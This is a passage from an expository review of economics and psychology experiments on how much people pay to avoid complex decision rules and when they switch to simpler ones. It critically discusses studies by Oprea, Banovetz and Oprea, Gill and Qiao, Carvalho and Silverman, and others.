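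For comparison, Oprea used an experiment by Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin in which participants chose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 options. Each option was a string of numbers to add up, and it was worth the total in money. Oprea calculated that, even on the shortest list, a person who took the first option above some acceptable level would lose far less on average than the $2.88 it would cost to find the best. The participants did behave like satisficers, often missing the best option, especially when it was far down the list.

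The dollar amounts are unreliable because the experiment tested only rules with two to four states, whereas choosing the best of 10 options takes nine and the best of 40 takes 39. The slider stopped at $6, so no participant could have reported a cost above $4, let alone $10. The cost of each additional state also appears to fall. With net transitions held at two, going from two states to three added $0.29, and going from three to four added $0.18. If each further state cost about 62 percent as much as the one before, the total would level off at around $2, however long the list. That guess is as crude as the straight line, but it fits the same three points.

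The prices also cover ten rounds of 20 letters, whereas a shopper goes through a list once. If every round is equally unpleasant, the $2.88 comes to $0.29 a round, and the comparison with satisficing becomes far less lopsided. If most of the burden lies in taking in the rule at the start, people may pay nearly as much to avoid one round as ten. However, as Oprea notes, seeing whether a letter is a or b takes no thought. Caplin, Dean and Martin's participants had to do a sum for every option, which would make a demanding procedure more tiresome than his estimates imply.

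### Distaste, fear of mistakes and time

A participant might pay to avoid a complex rule because she dislikes following it or because she expects to get it wrong and lose her earnings. The second reason alone can produce a positive price. If she doesn't mind the effort, is sure of managing the red rule, and expects to follow the blue rule correctly with probability p, she is indifferent when

p × payment = $2, or payment = $2 / p.

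At the mistake rates in the table, this comes to $2.38 for the rule in the worked example, which people got wrong 16 percent of the time, and $2.82 for the rule about an a, a b and another b, which they got wrong 29 percent of the time. So fear of mistakes could account for $0.38 of the first rule's cost and $0.82 of the second's. But it would make the second rule $0.44 more expensive than the first, and participants priced it $0.13 lower. Either they did not know which rules they had got wrong, or they gave little weight to their mistakes when setting prices.

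Oprea also repeated the estimates with only the 152 people who made at most one mistake in the first 14 rounds. They made mistakes less than 2 percent of the time in later rounds, so they had little reason to worry about them. Their prices were lower overall but followed the same pattern, with about $0.18 for a state, $0.10 for a transition and a saving of $0.39 from counting. He concludes that people pay mostly because they dislike following complex rules. The evidence supports that, although the price of a state was about a quarter lower in this group, which could partly reflect less worry about mistakes. It could equally reflect ability, since people who rarely make mistakes probably find the rules less of a strain.

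The value of time is an alternative explanation that is harder to rule out. The worked example took 59 seconds longer per round than the grim-like rule, or about ten minutes over ten rounds. Participants earned about $20 for a session of 90 to 120 minutes, so ten minutes were worth between $1.70 and $2.20. The two rules differed in price by only $1.04, so the value of time could in principle explain the whole difference.

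Two results make it unlikely that the prices reflect the value of people's time. In the first sessions people could leave as soon as they finished, while in later ones everyone had to wait for the slowest person, so they gained nothing by rushing through an easy rule. Prices were practically the same in both. Across individuals, the correlation between average time and average cost was only 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. Oprea suggests that most of the cost may come from learning the rule, which people do only once, or that both measures may be too noisy to reveal a stronger link.

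About 17 percent of participants gave the same answer for every rule. Most of them never moved the slider from its starting point of $2, which recorded a cost of zero. They may not have minded complexity, may have enjoyed it (which the slider couldn't record), or may have wanted to finish quickly. Their zeros lower the averages. Among the other participants, nearly 90 percent asked for more money as the number of states rose, and about two-thirds did so as the number of transitions rose.

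The design doesn't rule out the possibility that participants may have set prices according to what seemed fair. They priced 14 rules in a row, next to a trivially easy one, and could then adjust all their prices on a single screen. A person who thinks harder work deserves better pay might set the slider higher for the longer rules even if she wouldn't mind doing them. The real stakes discourage this, but the method is unfamiliar, and Oprea added warnings because people in similar experiments had misunderstood it.

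The sample limits the dollar figures too. Participants who did better on a set of reasoning and memory tests reported lower costs. The difference in cost between the lowest and highest possible scores was $1.80, more than the average cost of a rule. A group less practised at tests than university students might therefore pay considerably more to avoid a rule. The order of difficulty seems more reliable than the dollar figures. Gill and Qiao, who reused four of the rules in 2026 with higher pay, found the same order when they ranked the rules by mistakes in their pilot sessions.

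### Avoiding mental effort without rules or automata

Psychologists have measured the dislike of mental effort with quite different tasks. In *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (2010), Kool, McGuire and colleagues designed a "demand selection task". In the first of six experiments, 43 people chose 500 times between two decks of cards on a screen. Each card showed a coloured digit. Participants said whether the digit was below five if it was blue, or whether it was even if it was purple.

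The decks differed in one respect, which the researchers did not mention to participants. In one deck, the colour matched the previous card's 90 percent of the time, so participants could mostly keep doing the same thing. In the other, it matched only 10 percent of the time, so they had to keep switching. Participants chose the easier deck on 68 percent of trials, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the harder one.

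Kool and colleagues faced the same rival explanations as Oprea. They told participants that the session would last an hour regardless of speed, so choosing the easy deck would not let anyone leave sooner. Fourteen participants made mistakes at a higher rate on the easy deck. They should have preferred the hard deck if they were trying to avoid errors, but they chose the easy one 80 percent of the time. Twelve participants said they had noticed no difference between the decks, even after being told what it was. They chose the easy deck 71 percent of the time, and it is unlikely that they did so to please the experimenters.

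Effort-discounting tasks measure how much money people will give up to avoid effort, whereas a choice between decks shows only which one they prefer. In *Make it worth it*, young people chose between learning four words for €2 and learning two words for a smaller amount, which started at €1. The offer for two words rose each time a participant chose four words and fell each time they chose two, and each change was half the size of the last. After six choices, the offer was close to the amount at which the participant had no preference between the two options. If that amount was €1.60, the participant would give up €0.40 to avoid learning two more words.

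Researchers often measure what people will give up to avoid a complex rule with the "n-back" task, in which letters appear one by one and the participant has to spot any that match the letter n places earlier. *Exaggerated frontoparietal control over cognitive effort-based decision-making in young women* compared women with anorexia nervosa with a control group, and participants in both groups valued a reward less with every increase in n. The patients were better at the task overall but discounted the rewards about as much as the control group did, so greater ability evidently doesn't always come with less aversion to effort.

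Master, Curtis and Dayan (2024), in *Wagers for work*, tried to find out which part of the effort people dislike. They used nearly the same pricing method as Oprea, asking 100 people online to name a fair wage, from 1 to 5 points, for each round of a memory task. All rounds took equally long. On average, people asked for 2.8 points for the 2-back task and 2.4 for the 1-back. They also asked for 2.4 to watch for any letter that appeared three times in a row, although the researchers estimated that this required holding two letters in mind and the 1-back only one.

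Replacing items in memory with new ones seems to matter more than the number of items held there. Master and colleagues fitted 84 models of how people set their wages, and the best model for most participants included only this replacement cost. Errors explained very little, and time on each response explained nothing. The researchers could not rule out that a general expectation of hard tasks going wrong influenced the wages. Of the 270 people who agreed to take part, 170 dropped out or failed the practice and quiz stages, so those who remained may have disliked the work less than most people would.

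This is slightly at odds with Oprea's finding that a state costs twice as much as a transition, because states are the part of a rule that describes memory. But the number of states doesn't correspond exactly to the demand on memory. It counts all the situations a person might have to tell apart, while she is in only one of them at any moment and repeatedly has to update which one. If updating is the unpleasant part, it would make sense that people pay so little to avoid rules with an absorbing state, where the updating soon stops.

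*The unpleasantness of thinking*, a meta-analysis of 170 studies with 4,670 participants in 29 countries, covers a wider range of people and activities than any of these experiments. Its participants included health care and military employees as well as students. All the studies used the same questionnaire, on which people rate the effort and frustration of a task they have just done. Mental effort was associated with unpleasant feelings across many kinds of groups and tasks. Effort and unpleasantness are still distinct. In the working-memory experiment in *Mental effort and discomfort*, participants reported both while they worked, and only discomfort predicted whether they would be willing to do the task again. People who pay to avoid a complex rule may well be paying to avoid the discomfort of following it.

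People don't always avoid the harder task. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* adjusted tasks to each person's skill and offered two fairly similar levels of difficulty. As a group, participants were roughly indifferent, and some preferred the harder level. Demand selection tasks are better at detecting an average tendency than at telling people apart. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, nearly everyone avoided the harder option so consistently that the researchers could hardly rank them by how much they avoided effort.

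The alternative to following a rule also matters. *Do humans prefer cognitive effort over doing nothing* reports 12 studies in which the alternative to a task such as simple addition was to do nothing or to watch a computer do the work. The researchers found little evidence that people avoided the effort, and some hints that they preferred it. Oprea's participants had a similarly dull alternative, typing one letter 200 times, yet most still paid to do that instead of following a complex rule. His prices measure how much worse they found the rule than the typing. Someone who could spend the time on something she enjoys might pay a good deal more to avoid the rule.

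## Whether people switch to simpler rules when complex ones take effort

Oprea measured what people would pay to avoid rules he had written for them. Outside the laboratory, people mostly make up their own rules, and a dislike of complex ones matters most if it leads them to settle for rules that earn less. Banovetz and Oprea tested whether this happens, using a task in which players make up their own rules.

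### Trying the other arm

The task is a "two-armed bandit", named after the slot machine. In each round the player pulls one of two arms. Whichever arm she pulls first pays 0.65 every time. The other arm also pays a fixed amount, but until she tries it she knows only that it is equally likely to be 0, 0.65 or 1. After each round the game continues with probability δ.

Suppose she has pulled her starting arm once and the game has continued. She can expect 1/(1 − δ) more rounds, counting the one she is about to play. If her starting arm pays x per round, keeping it for the rest of the game earns her x/(1 − δ) on average. If she instead tries the other arm and then keeps the better one, her earnings depend on what the other arm pays.

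| The other arm pays | What she earns from now on | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | δx/(1 − δ) | She loses one round, then goes back to x |
| x | x/(1 − δ) | Both arms are the same |
| 1 | 1/(1 − δ) | She stays with the better arm |

Each case has a probability of one third, so trying the other arm is at least as good as staying if

x/(1 − δ) ≤ ⅓ × (δx + x + 1)/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 3(1 − δ) gives 3x ≤ δx + x + 1, which simplifies to

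x ≤ 1/(2 − δ).

With x = 0.65, this requires δ to be at least 2 − 1/0.65, or about 0.46. If δ were lower, the game would be too likely to end before she could benefit from a better arm. Banovetz and Oprea set δ at 0.9, which makes trying the other arm worthwhile for any x up to about 0.91. At x = 0.65, exploring earns 7.45 on average from the second round on, compared with 6.5 for staying.

### Six ways to play

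The best rule is therefore to try the other arm in round two, go back if it pays nothing, and otherwise stay. The general form of this rule takes four states. Banovetz and Oprea set out five simpler rules, building on work by Tilman Börgers and Antonio Morales. The averages below are calculated from the payoffs, multiplied by 100 as in the experiment.

| Rule | States | Average points per game |
|---|---|---|
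| Optimal, starting with either arm | 4 | 736 |
| Optimal, always starting with the same arm | 3 | 736 |
| Forgetful exploring | 2 | 692 |
| Never explore, starting with either arm | 2 | 650 |
| Never explore, always starting with the same arm | 1 | 650 |
| Pull an arm at random every round | 1 | 605 |

Someone who always starts with the same arm needs one fewer memory state, without giving anything up, because she never has to remember where she began. The forgetful explorer leaves an arm that pays 0 and keeps one that pays 1, but when she is on her starting arm she can't recall whether she has tried the other. She switches to the other arm with a fixed probability each round, ideally 19 percent, so she sometimes returns to an arm she has already found pays 0.

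### When the computer keeps track

In April and May 2020, Banovetz and Oprea recruited participants in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. Each played 20 games. One group of 60 had to keep track of the past themselves. To pull an arm, they typed one of two letters. The letters changed every round and appeared in random order, so participants couldn't use tricks such as resting a finger on the key for a good arm. The letter that came earlier in the alphabet always stood for the same arm.

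Another group of 60 played the same games, except that under each letter the screen also showed what that arm paid, or a question mark if they hadn't tried it in that game.

At almost every stage of the session, fewer than half of the participants who had to keep track played optimally, and they earned about a quarter less than they would have with optimal play. Most of those who saw the amounts played optimally. Of this second group, nearly 90 percent of those who had made at most one mistake in a quiz on the instructions were playing optimally by the end.

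Banovetz and Oprea also classified each participant by what she did in the last ten games. The table includes two more groups that they used to test other explanations.

| Who kept track of the past | Optimal | Never explored | Mostly random-looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 35% | 18% | 42% |
| Participant, while also memorising letters | 33% | 13% | 42% |
| Computer for ten games, then participant | 55% | 3% | 29% |
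| Computer | 72% | 12% | 3% |

The people in the last column often left an arm that paid the maximum or stayed on one that paid nothing. The rows don't add up to 100 percent because some participants fit none of the three descriptions.

The difference between the first and last rows is causal evidence that the burden of keeping track changes what people do, because the experimenters changed the display and very little else. Risk aversion can't explain the difference, since the payoffs and odds were the same for both groups. Misunderstanding is also an unlikely explanation, because the instructions were nearly identical and the gap was almost as wide among people who did well on the quiz. Of those people, 50 percent played optimally when they had to keep track and 85 percent did when the computer kept track for them. The experiment may understate the effect, because people playing at home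 could have made notes, although the instructions asked them not to.

Banovetz and Oprea describe the participants with the fuller display as using "maximally complex" rules. An automaton would need such a rule to reproduce their behaviour, but the participants probably weren't following one in their heads. With the amounts on the screen, a person can play optimally without remembering anything, by trying the question mark once she has seen a 65 and then typing the letter with the biggest number under it. Both groups may have preferred simple rules, and with the fuller display a simple rule earned as much as a complex one.

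This also helps explain an apparent conflict with Oprea's earlier result that people's prices for a rule stayed the same whether or not they could see all the past events. People given a list of past letters still have to work out where they are in the rule, whereas the bandit display made this unnecessary.

The amounts of money are harder to reconcile. Participants earned a bonus of three cents for each point by which their average game exceeded 700. Games lasted 11.4 rounds on average, so with ordinary luck someone who never explored would have earned a bonus of about $1.20, and someone who played optimally about $4.20. By Oprea's estimates, people would pay only about $0.80 to avoid a rule like the three-state optimal one for a similar number of rounds. Someone willing to pay only that much should have explored, yet 18 percent of the group that kept track never did, and many more chose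 almost at random. Perhaps comparing letters and arms was much more tiresome than typing x and y, or these participants disliked effort more than Oprea's students did. Some may also not have realised how much exploring was worth, in which case they misjudged the payoff rather than chose to save effort.

People sometimes err by choosing the more complex rule. Gill and Qiao let students choose between an easier rule and a harder one that paid more, and the students who chose badly took the harder one.

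### Slips, distraction and habit

Slips in trying to follow the best rule don't easily explain why people who have to keep track fail. Never exploring means pulling the same arm every round, which is hard to do by accident. Forgetfulness doesn't easily explain the random-looking play either, because a participant needed to remember only which arm she had just pulled to avoid the worst mistakes, such as leaving an arm that had just paid 100.

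Habits in the first round are clearer evidence that people simplify. Among participants who did well on the quiz and played optimally, 75 percent of those who kept track themselves habitually started with the same arm, compared with only 21 percent of those with the fuller display. Banovetz and Oprea counted a habit only if someone started with the same arm in at least nine of her last ten games, which happens about 2 percent of the time by chance. Since the habit neither raises nor lowers earnings, it is hard to explain except as a way to have less to remember. It also suggests that people are quite good at finding ways to simplify that don't reduce their earnings.

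However, the difference between the groups may come partly from the effort of reading the letters, not only from memory. Either way, people were avoiding effort. To start with the same arm, participants had to check which letter came first in the alphabet. Those who kept track had to check this anyway to know which arm they were pulling. Participants with the fuller display could otherwise ignore the alphabet, so a fixed starting arm would have given them extra work. Banovetz and Oprea recognise this small effort but treat it as equal in both groups.

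To test whether any added difficulty would have the same effect, Banovetz and Oprea gave another 60 people a memory task as well. A letter flashed up between rounds, and after every five rounds participants earned 300 points if they could type the five letters, nearly as much as from five pulls of a 65-point arm. They took almost twice as long over each choice as earlier participants, but those whose rules could be identified used almost the same mix of rules.

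| | 1 state | 2 states | 3 states | 4 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping track | 44% | 15% | 27% | 14% |
| Keeping track and memorising letters | 48% | 13% | 26% | 13% |

The share of people whose play fitted no rule rose from 13 to 23 percent. Banovetz and Oprea conclude that general difficulty makes people's play noisier but doesn't push them towards simpler rules. This is good evidence against the idea that people who seem to follow simple rules are just playing optimally with more mistakes.

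The result is also a slight problem for the cost account. Someone already holding five letters in mind should find it harder to remember anything about the arms, and if that raises the cost of keeping track, she should simplify more. Banovetz and Oprea think most of the cost of a state comes from having to respond to events in different ways, and much less of it from remembering them, as Oprea's earlier results suggest. If so, a memory task would leave the cost largely unchanged. The people willing to simplify may also have done so already, since nearly half were using a rule with one state.

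### Whether the display gave away the answer

The question mark on the fuller display reduces what the participant has to remember, but it also reminds her of something she hasn't tried and may show her a better way to play that she would not have thought of. If so, the 72 percent partly measures how easily people see the answer, and the comparison overstates what they do to avoid effort.

Banovetz and Oprea tested this in January 2022 with 61 new participants. The participants saw the amounts and question marks for ten games, then had to play the other ten without them, with no warning. After the change, 38 percent moved to a rule with fewer states, compared with 7 percent over the same stretch among people who kept the display throughout. Moves to more complex rules were about equally common in the two groups, at 15 and 13 percent. Most of those who simplified had just shown they could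 play a better way, so not knowing the best rule can't be the whole explanation.

Among participants who played ten games with help on the screen and then lost it, 55 percent played optimally in their last ten games. The figure was 35 percent among people who never had help and 72 percent among those who had it throughout. On a rough reading, about half of the 37-point gap between those two groups came from the effort of keeping track during play, and the other half disappeared once people had played ten games with the display.

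Those ten games could have taught people to explore, or they could have made a familiar rule less tiresome to follow, as practice did in Oprea's experiment. Banovetz and Oprea prefer the second explanation. But only two of the 61 people who lost the display never explored afterwards, compared with 11 of the 60 who had never seen it, which fits the first explanation better. Random-looking play was far more common among those who lost the display than among those who kept it, as we would expect if the effort itself puts people off. The numbers are small and the groups took part almost two years apart, so these comparisons separate the effects of learning and effort only roughly.

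### Strategies in repeated games

The repeated prisoner's dilemma, for which economists first worked out these ideas, is a less clean test. Researchers such as Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette have identified people's strategies either by estimating them from choices or by letting players choose an automaton. The popularity of simple strategies such as grim and tit-for-tat is consistent with complexity costs but doesn't test for them. No one in these comparisons made a strategy easier or harder to follow while keeping everything else the same, and a player might choose tit-for-tat because it is easy for the other person to recognise. Players also turn to more patient strategies when the computer sometimes changes moves at random. A trade-off between payoff and effort predicts this, but so does a theory in which effort doesn't matter and people look for what works.

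It is also uncertain whether people follow fixed automata at all. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed 12 experiments and found strong evidence that players choose partly at random in a given situation. They started from strategies that depend only on the previous round, and the simplest description they could not reject has three types of player, including defectors and cautious cooperators. A player who usually, but not always, cooperates after mutual cooperation may look like a grim player in one game and a tit-for-tat player in the next. The number of states in her best-fitting strategy could then be a misleading measure of how much she keeps track of.

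Jones (2014), in *Strategic complexity and cooperation*, directly changed how complex it was to cooperate. In some versions of the game, the action that counted as cooperating depended on the game's current state. In others, the action that counted as defecting depended on it. For example, cooperating might mean pressing the left button in one state and the right button in another, while defecting always means pressing the same button. Someone who always defects can then keep pressing that button and ignore everything else. A grim player has to know both whether the other player has ever defected and which button means cooperating in the current state.

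As the cost account predicts, participants used cooperative strategies less and simple selfish ones more when cooperation became more complex. They also cooperated less when Jones made defecting depend on the state, even though this made always defecting harder and left the act of cooperating as easy as before. The reason is that a grim player cooperates under the threat of defecting later, and the change made that threat harder to carry out.

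The change in the game caused the fall in cooperation, but the reason is less certain because two people are involved. A player who would follow the more complex strategy herself may still defect if she expects the other person to get confused or give up. Distinguishing this from her own difficulty with the strategy would require a separate measure of her expectations. Banovetz and Oprea used a task for one person partly to avoid complications of this kind. Jones also found that participants with higher standardised test scores were more likely to cooperate. This fits the idea that complex strategies take less effort for able people, but it is a correlation, and able people may also differ in how much they trust others or how far ahead they look.

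People can still use conditional rules despite this sort of complexity. In *Dynamic Incentives and Markov Perfection*, participants also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with two states, and they readily made their cooperation conditional. Jones's result therefore concerns how often people use such strategies rather than whether they can.

### When the choice itself is complex

In these experiments the hard part was carrying out a rule, but people may also turn to simple rules because the options are hard to compare. Arrieta and Nielsen (2024), in *Procedural Decision-Making In The Face Of Complexity*, looked for signs of this by examining how well people can explain their choices. Someone who follows a definite rule, such as "take the lottery with the better worst prize", can tell another person how to make the same choices more easily than someone who goes by feel.

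Participants chose between lotteries with two, three or ten possible prizes. At some point, without warning, each had to write a message explaining how she had been choosing. Other participants, called replicators, then tried to guess her choices, some with the message and some without it. Both sides earned more if the guesses were right. The message helped more when the lotteries had more prizes.

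| Possible prizes in each lottery | Rise in correct guesses | Rise in people whose every choice the replicator guessed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 points | 2 points |
| 3 | 5 points | 8 points |
| 10 | 12 points | 14 points |

The pattern was the same in another experiment, where people chose a charity from either two or six, and in a check that used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, instead of the human replicators.

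Because Arrieta and Nielsen varied the number of prizes themselves, they can conclude that complexity made people's choices easier to describe. If complexity only made people choose more erratically, their choices would have become harder to reproduce from a description.

The evidence for a link with effort is weaker. More people said they used shortcuts as the lotteries became more complex, and the choices of people who said this were easier to reproduce. Replicators also worked faster when following someone whose choices they could reproduce perfectly, which suggests that person's rule was easy to carry out. But people chose their own methods, so these comparisons can't show that anyone adopted a rule to save effort. People with reproducible choices were also more consistent and less likely to pick a lottery that was plainly worse than the alternative, but this may be because rules improve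 choices or because careful people are more likely to use rules.

Arrieta and Nielsen also leave open how people made the simple choices. They may have gone by instinct and switched to a rule only when they had no clear instinct. Or they may have used a rule all along, and a simpler one when the lotteries got more complex. Only the second account involves switching from a complex rule to a simple one. Arrieta and Nielsen lean towards the first, partly because messages about simple choices were no longer than messages about complex ones. If people had been describing more complicated rules for the simple choices, those messages might have been longer.

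Bargaining gives a clearer example of people falling back on a particular simple rule. In *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025), groups of three divided a prize by majority vote. Games lasted at most one, two or three rounds, and if the group rejected a proposal, another member could make one in the next round. In theory, the first proposer in the longer games can claim a large share of the prize, sometimes all of it, by finding the member who would do worst if bargaining continued. To find that member, she has to reason backwards from the last round.

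At the California Institute of Technology, experienced participants did this well in short games. When they made an offer to a single weak partner, they kept an average of 77 percent of the prize in one-round games, 69 percent in two-round games and just over half in three-round games. They split the prize about equally with the partner in 9 percent of these offers in one-round games, 7 percent in two-round games and 62 percent in three-round games.

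Proposers in the longer games turned to an equal split, which is about as simple a rule as they could use, because they could not easily tell what the best offer was. Once they knew the best offer, following it would have taken no more effort than splitting equally. They did not necessarily give anything up by splitting equally, because members gave more weight to fairness when they voted in the longer games. Given how members voted, equal offers to a weak partner were close to the best a proposer could make. The longer game caused the change in behaviour, but proposers' dislike of thinking does not explain all of it.

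### Satisficing in chess

Salant and Spenkuch went much further outside the laboratory, studying millions of online chess moves. They rejected maximising as an account of most players' choices. They also found that players were less likely to choose a winning move, and more likely to choose a losing one, when the move was harder to evaluate. The main results held in games with long time limits, so haste doesn't fully explain them.

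An online experiment with nearly 4,000 chess players tested whether the two measures of difficulty capture how hard a move is to judge. Each player was shown a move in each of 25 randomly chosen endgame positions and said whether it would win, draw or lose. Their answers were less accurate when the checkmate was further off and when the opponent had more replies.

Neither part of the study varied how much effort it took to keep looking, and the choices came from ordinary games, where the positions arose from play. The evidence that players stop at a good enough move is strong, but they could be stopping for some reason other than effort. In an endgame, one winning move is in theory as good as another, so a player who is sure of having found one loses nothing by playing it, whereas Simon's house seller may lose a lot by stopping early.

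If comparing moves were a serious burden, players might also choose worse when they had more moves to compare. Salant and Spenkuch found no sign of this in an earlier version of their study, after allowing for how good the available moves were. The result isn't decisive, because a satisficer who finds a winning move early never looks at the rest.

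## How well people judge when the simpler option is better

Judging whether someone was right to choose a simpler rule requires knowing what that person would have earned from the complex one. Gill and Qiao estimated this for 307 Purdue University students, who chose between easier and harder rules from Oprea's letter-typing experiment.

### Students who took on too much

Each student chose one rule from each of two pairs and then followed the rules she had picked. She had 60 seconds to type 20 letters. She earned the amount in the table below if she got all of them right, and $1 otherwise. The success rates come from a pilot in which 103 other students had to follow all the rules.

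| Pair | Rule | Pay for success | Success rate in pilot | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, easier | x until a, then y for good | $5.00 | 98.1% | $4.92 |
| 1, harder | x until a, then b have appeared, y until a, start over | $9.00 | 51.5% | $5.12 |
| 2, easier | x until a, y until a, start over | $6.50 | 75.7% | $5.16 |
| 2, harder | x until a, then b, then b have appeared, y until a, start over | $11.00 | 43.2% | $5.32 |

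The last payoff, for example, is 43.2% × $11 + 56.8% × $1 = $5.32. The harder rule was worth only $0.20 more than the easier one in the first pair and $0.16 more in the second, so the average student had almost no financial reason to prefer either. But the pilot paid $0.70 for each success, and students may have tried harder with $11 at stake.

Individual students could have much stronger reasons to choose the easier rule. In the first pair, the harder rule pays more on average if a student is more than half as likely to succeed at it as at the easier one. A student who would succeed at the harder rule only one time in five would earn $2.60 on average, compared with nearly $5 from the easier rule.

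Students chose the harder rule 51 percent of the time, and more able students chose it more often. Gill and Qiao measured ability with 11 visual pattern puzzles and estimated that a student with the highest possible score was 36 percentage points more likely to choose the harder rule than one with the lowest. The success rates also suggest that students sorted themselves by ability. In the second pair, the success rate for the easier rule was 76 percent in the pilot but only 53 percent among students who had chosen it, presumably because many of the better rule-followers had chosen the harder one.

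Because each student attempted only one rule in each pair, Gill and Qiao estimated her chance of success at the other. They estimated that about 75 percent of choices maximised expected earnings. In all the rest, the student took the harder rule when the easier one would have paid more on average. These mistakes cost about a third of what the student could have expected to earn. Students with higher puzzle scores seemed to choose slightly better, but the evidence for this is weak.

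### Why a dislike of effort didn't hold them back

These errors are hard to reconcile with the idea that people strongly dislike complexity. Gill and Qiao's calculation counts only money, so it would treat a student as mistaken for choosing the easier rule to avoid complexity when the harder one paid slightly more. The average payoffs were so close that even a modest dislike of complexity should have led some students to do this, yet the estimates show no such mistakes. A dislike of risk should have had the same effect, since the easier rule in the first pair offered a nearly certain $5. Counting effort would also make the actual mistakes look worse, because these students took on a harder task for a lower expected payoff.

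Perhaps the extra effort was too small to matter. Oprea's participants wanted $0.60 more to follow the harder rule in the second pair than the easier one, but that was for ten rounds, and Gill and Qiao's students faced only one. Spread evenly, the difference is $0.06 per round, which would sway only someone almost exactly indifferent. Even if most of the effort goes into learning the rule at the start, the students had to read both rules before choosing, so picking the easier one would not have spared them much. The stakes were also higher than in Oprea's experiment.

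This is plausible, but it implies that a dislike of complexity has little effect on one-minute tasks worth several dollars. It also doesn't explain why the students' errors were all towards the harder rule. If effort hardly mattered, we would expect errors in both directions.

Overconfidence could explain why students err toward the harder rule. Gill and Qiao asked students to guess their scores on the puzzles and defined overconfidence as the guess minus the score. Among students with the same score, those who overestimated it by two were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose the harder rule than those who underestimated it by two.

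However, the gaps between guesses and scores were spread roughly evenly around zero, so the students as a group weren't very overconfident about the puzzles. In the estimates, students who guessed higher than others with the same score were also better at following the rules, so their guesses may have reflected real ability that the 11 puzzles did not detect. Gill and Qiao did not measure confidence in following rules, so students could still have been overconfident about that, perhaps because a few practice rounds had gone well.

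The way Gill and Qiao estimated ability may also hide mistakes of caution. They treated choosing an easier rule as a sign of lower ability and choosing a harder rule as a sign of higher ability, which makes either choice more likely to look right. Their method can't easily explain why so many students seem to have taken on too much, so the finding that a quarter of choices were too ambitious is more secure than the finding that none were too cautious.

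### Opting out of investment decisions

People can also simplify too much, as Carvalho and Silverman found in *Complexity and Sophistication* (2019). They gave 25 investment problems to each of 700 US adults aged 18 to 90. In each problem, the participant had a sum of money to invest, and a coin toss decided what the investments paid.

Some participants chose between two assets. For example, asset A might cost $0.90 and pay $2 on tails, while asset B cost $1 and paid $2 on heads. Other participants had five assets, which were A, B and three mixtures of the two. One mixture would cost $0.93 and pay $1.40 on tails and $0.60 on heads. Participants could achieve the same payoffs with two assets as with five, so the extra assets made the problem more complex without improving what they could earn.

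Among people who had to invest, the average return was about 20 percent with two assets and 12 percent with five. Those with five assets took nearly twice as long and still made obvious mistakes more often. Heads and tails are equally likely, so nobody should bet more on the side that costs more, but participants did so in 28 percent of problems with two assets and 37 percent with five.

Carvalho and Silverman let some participants skip any problem and take a fixed payment of $2 to $20 instead. This option lowered the average payoff from $26.97 to $24.76, though it could have protected people who found five assets too many to handle. The least skilled bore most of the loss. The researchers measured skill by numeracy, financial literacy and the consistency of people's choices in an earlier experiment. The table gives their estimates for the two ends of the skill scale when there were five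 assets.

| | Least skilled | Most skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff if they had to invest | $24.11 | $28.99 |
| Average payoff if they could skip | $19.25 | $28.25 |
| Bet more on the costlier side, if they had to invest | 60% | 21% |
| Bet more on the costlier side, if they could skip | 30% | 25% |
| Skipped for less than they could have guaranteed themselves | 38% | 5% |

To see what the last row means, suppose a participant has $26 to invest at the prices above. She can buy about 13.7 shares each of A and B and receive about $27.37 whichever way the coin lands. If she takes a fixed payment of $20 instead, she gives up more than $7 for certain.

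Skipping saved work, so it was not necessarily bad judgement. Only one of the 25 problems counted for payment, so the least skilled lost an average of $4.86 over the whole session. People who had to invest took about 20 minutes to finish the 25 five-asset problems. If someone skipped half of them and saved ten minutes, a loss of $4.86 would work out to about $29 per hour saved. That is a high price for most people, though not an absurd one for avoiding a tedious task.

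Carvalho and Silverman tried to estimate the cost of attention from how strongly people responded to the amounts at stake. In their model, a person starts with a vague idea of what each option is worth and can make an effort to learn more. Holding asset prices fixed, the model implies that

odds of investing = K × (money to invest / fixed payment)^(1/λ),

where λ is the cost of attention and K covers everything else, such as attitudes to risk. They estimated λ at 1.66 for the less skilled half of participants and 0.76 for the more skilled half. If the money to invest doubles and the fixed payment stays the same, the odds of investing rise by a factor of about 1.5 for the less skilled and 2.5 for the more skilled.

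Less skilled people gave up more money than more skilled people did, and the difference in attention costs could explain 37 to 135 percent of that gap, depending on the assumed attitudes to risk. Carvalho and Silverman conclude that less skilled people may often have been sensible to opt out.

That conclusion has an old problem, which is that it infers a cost from the choice the cost is supposed to explain. A person who hasn't noticed that she can guarantee herself $27 will also respond weakly to the amounts, and the model will estimate a high cost of attention for her. The less skilled also spent less time on each problem when they had to invest, which could mean that they found attention costly or that they didn't realise how much they could gain from it. A separate measure, such as the pay they would want for working through one more problem, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

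Effort may help explain the contrast with Gill and Qiao's students. Skipping an investment problem saved nearly all the work, while the easier typing rule still required typing 20 letters. The participants also differed. The Purdue students averaged 8 out of 11 on the puzzles, and the most skilled of Carvalho and Silverman's participants lost almost nothing from having the option to skip.

### Ignoring a new tax

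People can also simplify a problem by ignoring part of it, which is sensible if that part makes little difference. In *Complex Tax Incentives*, Abeler and Jäger (2013) tested whether people are more likely to ignore small things than large ones.

In one experiment, 277 people in Nottingham moved sliders on a screen to the exact midpoint. Participants earned a fixed amount for each slider and paid taxes that rose with the number they completed, so at some point another slider would lose them money. They had to commit in advance to how many they would complete. For 80 participants, two tax rules determined the best number, which was 58. The other 197 faced 22 rules, some of which partly cancelled out, but the best number and the payoffs close to it were the same.

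With two rules, people chose the best number almost 40 percent of the time. With 22 rules, they did so 1.7 percent of the time, hardly more often than by chance, and earned 23 percent less over three rounds. They had no easy option that avoided the complexity.

After each of the first two rounds, Abeler and Jäger added one new tax or subsidy that was easy to understand and identical for both groups. People with the simple system almost never left their number unchanged, but those with the complex system did so 9 percent of the time. The people in the complex group who kept their number probably ignored the change, since they decided more than a minute faster than the rest of that group. People with lower scores on a combined measure of reasoning and mathematics also adjusted less to the new rules.

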